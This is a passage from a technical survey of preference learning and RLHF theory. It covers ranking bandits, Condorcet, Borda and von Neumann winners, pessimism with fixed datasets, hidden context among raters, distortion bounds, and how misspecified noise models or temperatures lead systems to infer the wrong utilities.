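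Longer rankings can also speed up learning when options are described by d features. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) bounds the utility shortfall after T rounds of ranking K options at order d/√(TK), up to logarithmic factors. Ranking eight options instead of two halves this bound. Earlier guarantees did not improve with longer rankings, and some got worse. Lee and colleagues nevertheless found that splitting each ranking into Bradley–Terry pairs was faster to compute and worked better in their experiments, as Katkuri and colleagues report.

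### Choosing questions for information alone

If regret during learning doesn't matter, as with paid raters, the system can choose the most informative questions. A D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the confidence set around the weights. For Bradley–Terry comparisons, the information from a question is proportional to the slope of the logistic choice curve at the utility gap between the two options. In the running example, the design devotes 47% of questions to A against B, 47% to B against C, and only 6% to A against C, because the user's choice between A and C is too predictable to be very informative.

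This is a poor plan for a system that serves users while it learns. Nearly half its rounds would show B and C, and its mean regret would be 0.5 per round. The design also depends on the utilities the system is trying to learn, so the system has to start from a rough estimate.

With many options, even finding the design is difficult, since there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four options from 100. *Comparing Few to Rank Many* (Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for designing questions of this kind for Plackett–Luce users. The algorithm improves the design in steps, considering only a random part of the problem at each one.

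A compromise is to ask about the most uncertain options among those that could still be best. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses this as a fallback. Its system starts with a designer's reward function, which may have loopholes, and learns corrections from people's preferences. It usually asks people to compare the behavior that the corrected function produces with a trusted reference. If that comparison would be much less informative than another, or if one of the two behaviors can no longer be the best, it asks about the most uncertain pair instead. In small, fully specified environments with linear rewards and Bradley–Terry answers, the system's cumulative regret is of order √T.

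### Winners without utilities

Some algorithms do without utilities and use only the probability that one option beats another. Researchers then have to decide what counts as the best option, and they use three main definitions:

- The **Condorcet winner** beats each other option more than half the time. Regret is the amount by which its win rate against the options shown exceeds 50%.
- The **Borda winner** has the highest average win rate against the other options. Regret is the shortfall in average win rate.
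- The **von Neumann winner** is a random mix of options that wins at least half the time against any opponent. Regret is the amount by which the most successful fixed opponent would have beaten the options shown more than 50% of the time over the whole run.

They can disagree, as with the earlier user who answers ABC 60% of the time and BCA 40%:

| User's rankings | Condorcet | Borda | von Neumann |
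|---|---|---|---|
| ABC 60%, BCA 40% | A | B | always A |
| ABC 40%, BCA 35%, CAB 25% | none | B | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |

For the user in the top row, always presenting A gives a Borda regret of 0.1 per round and always presenting B gives a Condorcet regret of 0.1 per round, so no system can bring both to zero. The other user's preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. There is always a von Neumann winner, but here it gives C a higher probability than B, even though C has the lowest average win rate.

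If the user does have utilities and follows Bradley–Terry, the Condorcet winner is the option with the highest utility. In the running example, the utility regret is then at most 2.6 times the Condorcet regret. This factor grows only in proportion to the range of utilities, because even a small shortfall in utility shows up in a direct comparison with the best option. SE-POPO looks for strong opponents for the same reason.

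The Beat the Mean algorithm, which Yue and Joachims published in 2011, finds a Condorcet winner under a weak form of transitivity. Let ε(i, j) be the amount by which i's win rate against j exceeds 50%. If A is the best option and B is better than C, strong transitivity requires ε(A, C) to be at least as large as both ε(A, B) and ε(B, C). Yue and Joachims require only that γε(A, C) be at least that large for some number γ ≥ 1. They also assume that ε(A, C) is no larger than ε(A, B) + ε(B, C). The user in the top row has ε(A, B) = 0.1, ε(A, C) = 0.1 and ε(B, C) = 0.5, so strong transitivity fails, but the relaxed condition holds with γ = 5.

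The algorithm repeatedly takes the option with the fewest comparisons and compares it with a random opponent. When one option's average win rate is clearly below another's, the algorithm removes the lower one and deletes all its comparisons. For this user, B starts with an average win rate of 70%, A with 60% and C with 20%, so the algorithm removes C. Deleting C's comparisons puts A ahead of B, by 60% to 40%. With K options, cumulative regret is of order K log T with high probability, multiplied by a factor that rises steeply with γ and divided by the smallest margin between the best option and any other.

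A learner that shows more than two options at once must also choose between targeting the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers both targets, for preferences that follow a fixed distribution and for preferences that an adversary may change.

### Why a fixed dataset calls for pessimism

Optimism relies on being able to correct a mistake by asking another question. Much of RLHF uses a dataset collected in advance, so the system must choose without further answers.

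Suppose the data contain many comparisons of A and B, but only three between A and an obscure option as poor as C. The obscure option has a 4% chance of winning at least two of the three. With 50 such options, the chance that at least one looks better than A is about 86%. A system that picks the highest estimate will often pick a poor option that won by chance.

The remedy is to choose the option with the highest lower confidence limit. If an option has won two of its three comparisons, Hoeffding's inequality allows any true win rate from 0 to 100%. A pessimistic system, which follows this rule, therefore does not choose that option, while an optimistic system shows it to collect more data.

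Each rule has a simple guarantee. Let L(y) be the lower limit for option y, and let ŷ be the option with the highest one. If all the limits hold,

U(y∗) − U(ŷ) ≤ U(y∗) − L(ŷ) ≤ U(y∗) − L(y∗)

A pessimistic system's loss is at most its uncertainty about the best option, so the data on other options can be sparse. But if the dataset hardly covers the best option, the system may never choose it. An optimistic system's loss is at most its uncertainty about the option it chooses, and that uncertainty shrinks each time the user judges that option.

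Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study a learner that starts from existing preference data and then collects more comparisons. The existing data may be biased or unlike the cases the learner will face. Pessimism alone cannot correct such a bias, because a lower confidence limit accounts for the uncertainty from having few answers, but not for answers that consistently favor the wrong option.

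## When rankings hide how much better one option is

Rankings can also favor the option that is worse on average, even if every one of them is correct. Suppose A is better than B by 0.1 in 60% of rounds, and B is better than A by 1 in the other 40%. A deterministic user ranks A first more often, but B is better on average by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34.

More rankings do not help, because a user with very different utilities could give the same rankings. If A led by 1 in 60% of rounds and B led by 0.1 in the rest, A would be better by 0.56 on average. Suppose a system cannot predict which kind of round is coming and presents A in a share x of rounds. Its average regret is 0.34x if B is better on average and 0.56(1 − x) if A is. For every x, at least one of these is 0.21 or more.

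### What noise reveals about a gap

A noisy user can give the system information that a deterministic user cannot. Under the Plackett–Luce model, if one option beats another with probability p, the utility gap between them is

gap = τ · ln(p/(1 − p))

If the temperature is known to be 0.5, a win rate of 0.731 means the two options differ in utility by 0.5. Estimating this gap requires knowing the temperature, because rankings depend only on the ratio of utility to temperature. A deterministic user picks the better option every time, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.001, so the answers show only which option is better.

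The formula assumes a constant gap. When the gap varies, the win rate is an average over several points on a curve, and the formula generally doesn't return the average gap. For the opening example, where B's true average lead is 0.34, it gives:

| Temperature | B's win rate | B's average lead according to the formula |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 40% | only the sign, which is wrong |
| 0.05 | 47.2% | −0.006 |
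| 0.1 | 56.1% | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.250 |
| 5 | 51.7% | 0.339 |

Noise makes the choice nearly random when A is slightly better, but B still wins most comparisons in which it is much better. The choice curve is almost straight for gaps much smaller than the temperature, so at a temperature of 5 the win rate reflects the average gap almost exactly. However, the win rate is then close to 50%, which makes the more frequent winner harder to identify. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 5,200 comparisons are enough to identify B as that winner with 95% confidence at this temperature, compared with about 100 at a temperature of 0.5.

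### When no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret

Moderate noise helps in this example, but Liu and colleagues prove that it doesn't help in general. They consider two ways a user might rank options. A customer who visits once ranks them by their utility at that moment, while a long-term customer with a good memory ranks them by their average utility so far. In both cases, the ranking follows the Plackett–Luce model, and they measure the system's regret against the best single option over the whole run.

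For rankings by current utility, the proof uses a temperature of 0.1 and two sets of utilities, drawn afresh in each round:

| A's lead over B | A's average lead | How often the user ranks A first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 in 31% of rounds, 0.15 in 69% | −0.05 | 56.8% |
| −0.02 in 58% of rounds, 0.1 in 42% | 0.03 | 56.8% |

The rankings have the same distribution in both cases, so the system behaves the same on average. By the same calculation as before, its expected regret in one of the two cases is at least about 0.019 per round, or 190 after 10,000 rounds. The theorem holds for every temperature up to 0.1, even if the user ranks all the options every time.

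A user who remembers past rounds would solve the opening example, because B's average soon exceeds A's. The difficulty returns if utilities can change in any pattern. Suppose A starts with a total lead of 0.5, and then the option ranked second always earns 1 while the leader earns 0. The leader changes every round, so a system that presents the leader earns nothing, while always presenting A would earn about 0.5 per round. Presenting the option ranked second would beat this pattern, so the proof also includes patterns in which the leader keeps earning for a while before its rival catches up. A deterministic user gives the same ranking throughout that period, so the system cannot tell whether the lead is growing or shrinking.

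This argument requires an extremely reliable user. After 10,000 rounds, a total lead of 0.5 is a difference of only 0.00005 between the averages, and the user must always rank them correctly. The temperature must therefore be at most of order 1/(T log T), where T is the number of rounds. In the proof, this limit is about 0.000003 for 10,000 rounds. Regret is then linear in T, up to logarithmic factors.

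The result is stronger when the user remembers only the options that the system presented. Suppose A has a utility of 0.1 and B of 0 for 1,000 rounds, and then A has 0 and B has 0.2 for another 1,000. A system that presented the better option each time would leave the user with averages of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. Over the next 2,000 rounds, there are two possibilities:

- A has a utility of 0 and B has 1, so B is the best single option over the whole run.
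- A has a utility of 0.4 and B has 0.2, so A is the best single option.

In both cases the user keeps ranking B first. Even if A now has a utility of 0.4, the system must present it 500 more times before A's average catches up with B's. Each of these trials adds 1 to the regret if A's utility is instead 0. However many trials the system makes, its total regret is at least 150 in one of the two cases, and this bound grows in proportion to the length of the phases. Liu and colleagues use the same phases in their proof, which allows temperatures of order 1/log T.

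### Utilities that change slowly

The examples with linear regret rely on large or frequent changes. In the opening example, the difference in utility between A and B changes by 1.1 whenever the lead switches, which adds up to about 5,300 over 10,000 rounds. Liu and colleagues obtain positive results by assuming that the total change P grows more slowly than T.

Their algorithm takes the most recent m rankings and calculates how often each option beats a reference option. It converts these win rates into utilities with the formula above, using the known temperature, and passes the estimates to a standard algorithm for numerical utilities. If the user ranks all the options, the error of each estimate is at most, with high probability,

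τ(exp(1/τ) + 1)² · √(ln(4n/δ)/m) + total change within the last m rounds

where n is the number of options and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor in front of the square root is large at both extremes of temperature:

| Temperature | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 49 million | 35 | 14 | 14 | 44 | 404 |

The low-temperature problem is the one described earlier for nearly perfect users. At high temperatures, the answers hardly depend on the utilities.

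A larger m averages out more of the noise but includes older utilities. If the temperature is treated as constant, the errors over T rounds add up to about T/√m + mP. The two terms are equal when m = (T/P)^(2/3), which gives a total of order P^(1/3) · T^(2/3). If P grows as √T, the cumulative regret is of order T^(5/6), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret would then take 64 times as many rounds, compared with four times for a bound of order √T. If the user ranks only the presented options, the system must also try each option regularly, and the bound rises to P^(1/5) · T^(4/5).

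If the user ranks all the options by average utility, the guarantee doesn't require a limit on how much utilities change, because an average over t rounds can move by at most 2/t in one round. The system must use an algorithm that reacts gradually to new estimates, and the best balance again gives regret of order T^(5/6), up to logarithms. If the user has experienced only the presented options, the guarantee requires P to grow more slowly than T^(1/3). Nobody knows whether this assumption is necessary at a constant temperature.

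Simulations suggest that the algorithm tolerates more change than the proof allows. With ten options, ten million rounds and temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2, regret was sublinear when the total change was T^0.7, or about 79,000. However, Liu and colleagues tried several settings for each test, including windows of 50,000 to 150,000 rankings, and reported the best. A live system could not do this.

They also tested the algorithm on choosing among four language models: Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The system drew prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, and sampled models to answer them. Scores from a separately trained model served as the user's utilities, and the system received only rankings based on average scores. Average regret fell over time, but it was measured against the best single model for all prompts, so the test does not show that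 the system learned to pick the best model for each prompt.

### Hidden gaps when utilities do not change

Not knowing the size of the gaps between options also raises regret in a stable environment. *Bandits with Ranking Feedback* (Maran, Bacchiocchi et al., 2024) studies a user whose experience with an option varies from trial to trial around a fixed average. After each trial, the user correctly ranks all the options by their average so far.

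With numerical payoffs, regret in a fixed problem can grow as slowly as log T. Maran and colleagues prove that this is impossible with rankings alone. Suppose A always gives 1 and B always gives 0. To keep regret logarithmic, a system can try B only about log T times. Now suppose B is slightly better than A but has bad luck in its early trials. The user still ranks A first from the start, so the system again tries B only about log T times. The probability that B's bad luck lasts through all these trials is at least of order 1/√T, and the resulting regret is proportional to T. Expected regret is therefore at least of order √T. A system that saw the payoffs could tell the two problems apart immediately.

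Their DREE algorithm tries every option at least (ln t)^(1+δ) times by round t and otherwise presents the top-ranked one. Its regret is close to logarithmic. With δ = 1, it tries each option at least 85 times in 10,000 rounds. A smaller δ requires fewer trials but can greatly increase the regret bound, which contains the factor exp((2/Δ²)^(1/δ)), where Δ is the utility gap. For a gap of 0.5, this factor is about 3,000 at δ = 1 and about 6 × 10²⁷ at δ = 0.5.

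No algorithm can avoid this kind of trade-off. If regret grows at most as T^α in each fixed problem, and at most as T^β with the same constant for all gaps, then 2α + β must be at least 1. An algorithm with nearly logarithmic regret in each problem therefore can't have a useful guarantee that covers all gaps. The algorithm R-LPE achieves regret of order √T across all gaps, up to logarithms, when the payoffs are normally distributed. It uses the whole history of rankings, because options that often swap places are probably close in utility. But for two options, its proven bound, 62n⁴(ln T)²√T, exceeds T until about 500 billion rounds.

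### Rankings from different people

The opening example can also describe a population in which 60% of people prefer A by 0.1 and 40% prefer B by 1. A system trained on everyone's answers together has the same problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's inputs, such as the identity of the person, the day of the week or the instructions that a rater followed.

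They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data still ranks the options by their Borda score, or average win rate. The argument is short if the data compare every pair equally often. Predicted wins again match observed wins at the best fit, so

Σ_b σ(û(a) − û(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where û is the fitted score, p(a, b) is the share of comparisons in which a beats b, and the sums cover all the other options. The function σ is increasing, so an option with a higher fitted score has a larger sum on the left. It must therefore also have a larger sum on the right, which is its average win rate times the number of opponents.

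In one example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on customers' preferences, including whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US program for low-income students. Suppose 20% of customers gain 1 unit of utility from this information, and the other 80% lose 0.05 because they have to read past it. Including the information raises average utility by 0.16, but it loses 80% of comparisons. It would still lose 80% of them if the low-income students gained 100 units instead of 1.

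A majority vote can get every pair right while the fitted model still gets the order wrong:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Most people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, and the average utilities follow the same order. But the fitted model puts B first, as it did for the earlier user who gave the same mix of rankings. Presenting B instead of A lowers average utility by 0.46 per person.

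The order of average utilities can still be recovered from anonymous comparisons if the effects of hidden context on different options are independent and have the same distribution, under a mild condition on that distribution. Random utility models usually make this assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without it, no deterministic method can always recover the order from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

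Their method for detecting the problem estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of one number. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the combined data. An ordinary scoring model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into answering harmfully. Scoring each response by the low end of its estimated range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This approach favors responses that do well under both standards, rather than those with the highest average utility.

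### Results that depend on which options people compare

As the case of duplicate options showed, average win rates depend on the opponents. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that this affects direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate scoring model. They give an example with two equally large groups and a temperature of 1:

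| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for one group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for the other group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2% of direct comparisons. But response 1 beats response 3 in 57.5% of comparisons, while response 2 beats it in only 52.0%. DPO favors response 2 when response 3 makes up 2% of the responses in the data, but favors response 1 when response 3 makes up 4%. The average utilities are the same in both cases, and more data of the same kind would not correct the result.

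Compromise options can also win when few people care much about them. In another example, a third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third reverse the values for long and short summaries, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each.

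Shirali and colleagues found similar differences in survey data. They took 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question about buying an electric vehicle, grouped them by political leaning, and estimated utilities from them. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility, but "not too likely" had the highest Borda score. Moderately changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons produced a different Borda winner.

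### How much average utility is lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility that a method achieves with unlimited data. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same temperature.

If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

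D = (1/(2τ)) · (1 + exp(−1/τ)) / (1 − exp(−1/τ))

when there are many options. At a temperature of 0.1, this is 5. To see why, suppose 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.01. Nearly everyone in the small group picks the special answer, while the large group chooses almost at random, so the special answer wins half its comparisons against each of the others. The others also tie among themselves. The data are therefore all coin tosses, and the system has no way to identify the special answer, although its average utility is five times as high.

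Distortion can be high even when regret is low. Here, missing the special answer gives a regret of only 0.038 per person. If the small group instead made up 46% of people and the others valued the ordinary answers at 0.25, every comparison would still be a coin toss. Distortion would fall to 3.4, but regret would rise to 0.32.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for the von Neumann winner, which is a random mix of options. The proof replaces the choice curve with a straight-line limit. For any two options x and y,

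P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ (1/τ) · [L · U(x) − ℓ · U(y)]

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero and ℓ = τ · (σ(1/τ) − 1/2) is its average slope up to the largest possible gap. The right side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality also holds for averages over people and over mixes of options. The Nash mix wins at least half the time against the best option, which makes the left side zero or positive. The best average utility is therefore at most L/ℓ times that of the Nash mix, and L/ℓ equals D.

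For standard preference learning, the proof uses this kind of limit twice, which squares the bound:

| Temperature | Lowest possible distortion, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for standard preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 25 |

More consistent answers therefore make the guarantee worse.

These upper bounds for standard preference learning assume that the system can present any option. In RLHF, a penalty or limit usually keeps the model close to its original version, and distortion can then grow exponentially as the temperature falls. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and nearly all people value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two in 10,000 value only B, at 1. If almost all comparisons pit A or B against C, B wins slightly more often than A because its few supporters nearly always choose it. The fitted model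 then scores B above A. This does no harm if the system can present C, but if the original model almost never produces C, RLHF chooses B, although A's average utility is 500 times as high. Nash learning keeps its guarantee because it compares its choice with every alternative that the limit allows.

That guarantee covers the population as a whole, but *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it does not extend to subgroups, so a particular group of users may do much worse. The assumption of a common temperature also matters, because without it someone with mild preferences who answers very consistently can count for as much as someone with strong preferences who answers less carefully.

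### Recovering the strength of preferences

Several independent answers from the same person can reveal information that a single answer does not. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies a setting in which each person compares the same two options d times. Given enough people, d of order log(1/Δ) is necessary and sufficient to rank the options correctly, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two options.

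The obvious method estimates each person's gap by maximum likelihood, limits it to the possible range and averages the results. This can need on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, because cutting off estimates that are too high, but not those that are too low, biases the average. One of their better methods counts a person's wins W for an option and estimates its lead as

τ · (H_W − H_(d−W)), where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k and H₀ = 0

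For a true gap of 0.5 at temperature 0.5, the average of this estimate is 0.231 with one comparison, 0.464 with five and 0.496 with ten. The bias shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, d, and averaging over many people removes the random error.

People whose answers are nearly deterministic still need many more repeats. At a temperature of 0.1, the estimated gap from ten comparisons can't exceed 0.29, even if the true gap is 1. The repeats must also be independent, which is doubtful if people remember their previous answer. Existing data rarely include so many answers per person. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, or fewer than three per user.

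Response times may be easier to collect, and people often decide faster when one option is clearly better. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under its model of how people decide, choices combined with response times are enough to find the option with the highest average utility as the amount of data grows. The distortion is then 1, which single choices alone cannot guarantee.

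## When the assumed model of the user's errors is wrong

Every method of turning answers into utilities assumes something about how the user errs. If that assumption is wrong, more answers can make the system more confident in the wrong utilities. In the worst case, the system gets the utilities backwards, because someone who usually picks A may value A most and occasionally err, or value A least and usually err.

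### Many explanations for the same answers

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a pair made up of a reward function, which plays the role of utility, and a planner, which turns rewards into behavior. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair explains the person if applying the planner to the rewards gives exactly the observed behavior. The paper assumes the system already knows how the person acts in every situation, so the difficulty in inferring the rewards isn't a lack of data.

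At least three pairs explain how often the Plackett–Luce user in the running example picks each option:

| Explanation | Utilities of A, B and C | How the user picks |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy maximizer | 1, 0.5, 0 | Favors better options, with temperature 0.5 |
| Noisy minimizer | 0, 0.5, 1 | Favors worse options, with temperature 0.5 |
| Habit | 0, 0, 0 | Picks A 66.5%, B 24.5% and C 9.0% of the time, whatever they are worth |

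Any utilities can explain any behavior, because we can always define a planner that ignores the utilities and produces the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function fits the behavior and makes the system's regret at least half the largest possible. In the example this is a regret of 0.5, the same limit as for the honest user and the consistent liar, whose answers were also identical.

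When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the explanation, and argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help here.

A program that describes a planner and its rewards needs only a few more instructions to reverse the sign of the rewards and make the planner reverse them back before using them. The behavior stays the same. Applying the same change again gives back the original pair of planner and rewards, so neither pair can be much simpler than the other.

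Empty explanations are also simple. Any program that specifies a planner and its rewards can produce the behavior with one more instruction, which runs the planner on the rewards. A few more instructions turn a program for the behavior into an explanation such as "this person has no preferences, only habits" or "this person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do". Empty explanations are therefore never much more complex than the simplest explanation that fits.

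Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation we would accept is much more complex than the empty ones. It would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. They support the conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, but do not prove it.

One objection is that the proof only limits the difference in length, so the right explanation could still be the shortest by a few bits. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit advantage would mean odds of 1,024 to 1. But this is little help in choosing between the maximizer and the minimizer, since finding the largest number in a list takes about as much code as finding the smallest. Another objection is that the argument would apply equally to physics, where we also split what we observe into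 laws and starting conditions. Simplicity may work well there for predicting events, but all three explanations in the table predict the same choices and disagree only about what would be good for the user.

### Assumptions and evidence that help

The system therefore needs assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as approximately rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. For some purposes, it is enough to assume bounded noise. If no two options are equally good and the user picks the better one of any pair more often than not, we can rule out both that the user is minimizing reward and that the user is acting only from habit. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational.

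A less rigid approach starts with a planner that makes only random errors and adapts it to fit someone who errs systematically. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising.

Questions with known answers provide another kind of evidence. A user who gets 80 out of 100 of them right is not a minimizer on those questions. Applying this to other questions still requires assuming that the user errs in the same way when nobody knows the answer.

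### What a wrong temperature does

Suppose we have the right kind of model but the wrong temperature. The win rates reveal only the ratio of utility to temperature, so

estimated gap = (assumed temperature / true temperature) · true gap

Suppose our user's true temperature is 0.5, but the system assumes it is 1. The system then estimates the gap between A and B as 1 instead of 0.5, and the gap between A and C as 2 instead of 1. Every gap doubles but the order stays the same, so the mistake adds no regret if the system presents the top option.

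The scale of the utilities matters when the system weighs utility against something else, such as the penalty in RLHF for moving away from the original model. Doubling the utilities has the same effect as doubling the penalty parameter η. In the earlier example with η = 2, this raises the share of A from 66.5% to 86.7% and lowers utility regret from 0.212 to 0.075, but it also moves the model farther from the original than the designer intended.

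With several users, a wrong temperature can also change the order. Suppose two people compare A and B, and the system assumes a temperature of 1 for both:

| | A's true lead | True temperature | How often they pick A | A's estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 2 | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| Person 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 11.9% | −2 |
| Average | 0.25 | | 37.1% | −0.75 |

A is better on average, but the system presents B, because the second person's mild preference looks strong when they answer so consistently. The average regret is 0.25 per person, and more answers from these two people don't reduce it.

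The same mistake can happen with one user who finds some questions harder than others. Suppose the system compares two answers with a reference answer. The first is short and 0.5 better than the reference. The user judges short texts carefully, with a temperature of 0.25, so this answer wins 88.1% of the time. The second is long and 1 better than the reference, but the user skims long texts, with a temperature of 1, so it wins only 73.1% of the time. A system that assumes one temperature for both will present the first answer and have a regret of 0.5. Comparing the two answers directly would avoid the mistake, because the better one wins more than half the time at any temperature.

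### Errors of the wrong kind

Users also make mistakes that have nothing to do with utility, such as pressing the wrong button. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, analyze labels that flip at random with probability η. If an option would otherwise win with probability P, it now wins with probability

P + (1 − 2P) · η

A system that knows the user's temperature of 0.5 but not about the flips underestimates every gap. With 20% flips:

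| True gap | Observed win rate | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63.9% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 72.8% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 78.9% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 80.0% | 0.69 |

The better option still wins each pair, so a single user loses nothing in the long run. But a gap of 5 now looks only 1.4 times as large as a gap of 1. If 20% of people prefer A by 5 and 80% prefer B by 1, A is better by 0.2 on average, but even a system that estimates each person's gap separately will conclude that B is better by 0.26.

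Bias is different because it can reverse a pair. Suppose the user overrates each option by some amount between 0 and b, perhaps because it is long or flattering, and the system learns these inflated utilities perfectly. It then presents an option ŷ whose inflated utility is at least that of the best option y∗. This gives

U(y∗) − U(ŷ) ≤ (amount by which the user overrates ŷ) − (amount by which they overrate y∗) ≤ b

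The regret is at most b per round, so a small bias does limited harm. But if the user overrates B by 0.6, they rank it above A, so the system presents B every time, with a regret of 0.5 per round.

Armstrong and Mindermann point to earlier work showing that models of random error can fail because repeated suboptimal actions distort the estimate. Under such a model, someone who gives in to the same temptation every evening appears to want to give in.

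### Judging a decision instead of its result

The model can also be wrong about what the user is judging. Most methods assume that people comparing two short clips of behavior, such as a robot driving, prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this total the partial return in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They propose that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of optimal behavior.

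They call that shortfall regret, but it is a property of the behavior the user is shown, while the learner's regret measures the system's own proposals. To keep the two apart, we can call it decision loss. When actions have predictable results, it is

decision loss = best possible total from the start − (reward during the clip + best possible total from the end)

Suppose a van is five steps from its goal and pays 1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away:

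| Clip | Partial return | Cost from there to the goal | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the goal | −2 | 3 | 5 − (2 + 3) = 0, with both sides counted as costs |
| Away from the goal | −2 | 7 | (2 + 7) − 5 = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the standard model predicts that people will choose at random. At a temperature of 1, the decision-loss model predicts that they will choose the first clip 98.2% of the time.

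When results depend on luck, decision loss measures each action by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues prove that if users judge clips by decision loss, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair identify the optimal behavior. Optimal clips have zero loss and all others have positive loss, so the optimal clips are exactly those that users never rank below another. The result holds even if users make no random errors.

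Partial return gives no such guarantee. Suppose a robot can choose a safe option that returns 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning r and losing 10. Users who judge by partial return rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last for every positive r, but the gamble has the higher expected return only when r is above 10. If r could be 9 or 11, the rankings don't reveal which. Whatever the robot does, its expected regret is at least 0.25 per round in one of the two cases.

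A similar problem occurs in tasks that end at a goal. Changing the reward for each step from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to every clip of equal length, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them, but it makes avoiding the goal the best policy.

Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real people better by teaching 50 participants the rewards in a delivery game and collecting 1,812 comparisons from them. Cross-entropy, which is lower for better predictions, was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for decision loss. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the answers participants gave, so even the better model left most of the variation unexplained.

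The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 comparisons, the decision-loss model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had selected some of the clips to help the partial-return model. Without those clips, it led to worse driving than choosing actions at random.

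The decision-loss model assumes that people recognize good play, which is less likely in areas they know little about. The distinction also matters less for most language-model training, where the user compares single responses instead of sequences of actions.

### How often annotators agree

Published noise rates for preference data are high. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. Liang and colleagues cite studies that found rates of 20% to 40% in various settings, with both human and AI annotators.

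If every question has one right answer and errors are independent, two annotators agree with probability (1 − η)² + η². This is 68% for an error rate of 20%, 62.5% for 25% and 52% for 40%. But low agreement does not show that people are making errors. In each of the following groups, A wins 73.1% of comparisons with B:

| Group | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
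| Everyone prefers A and errs 26.9% of the time | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| 78.9% prefer A, and everyone errs 10% of the time | 60.7% | 82.0% |
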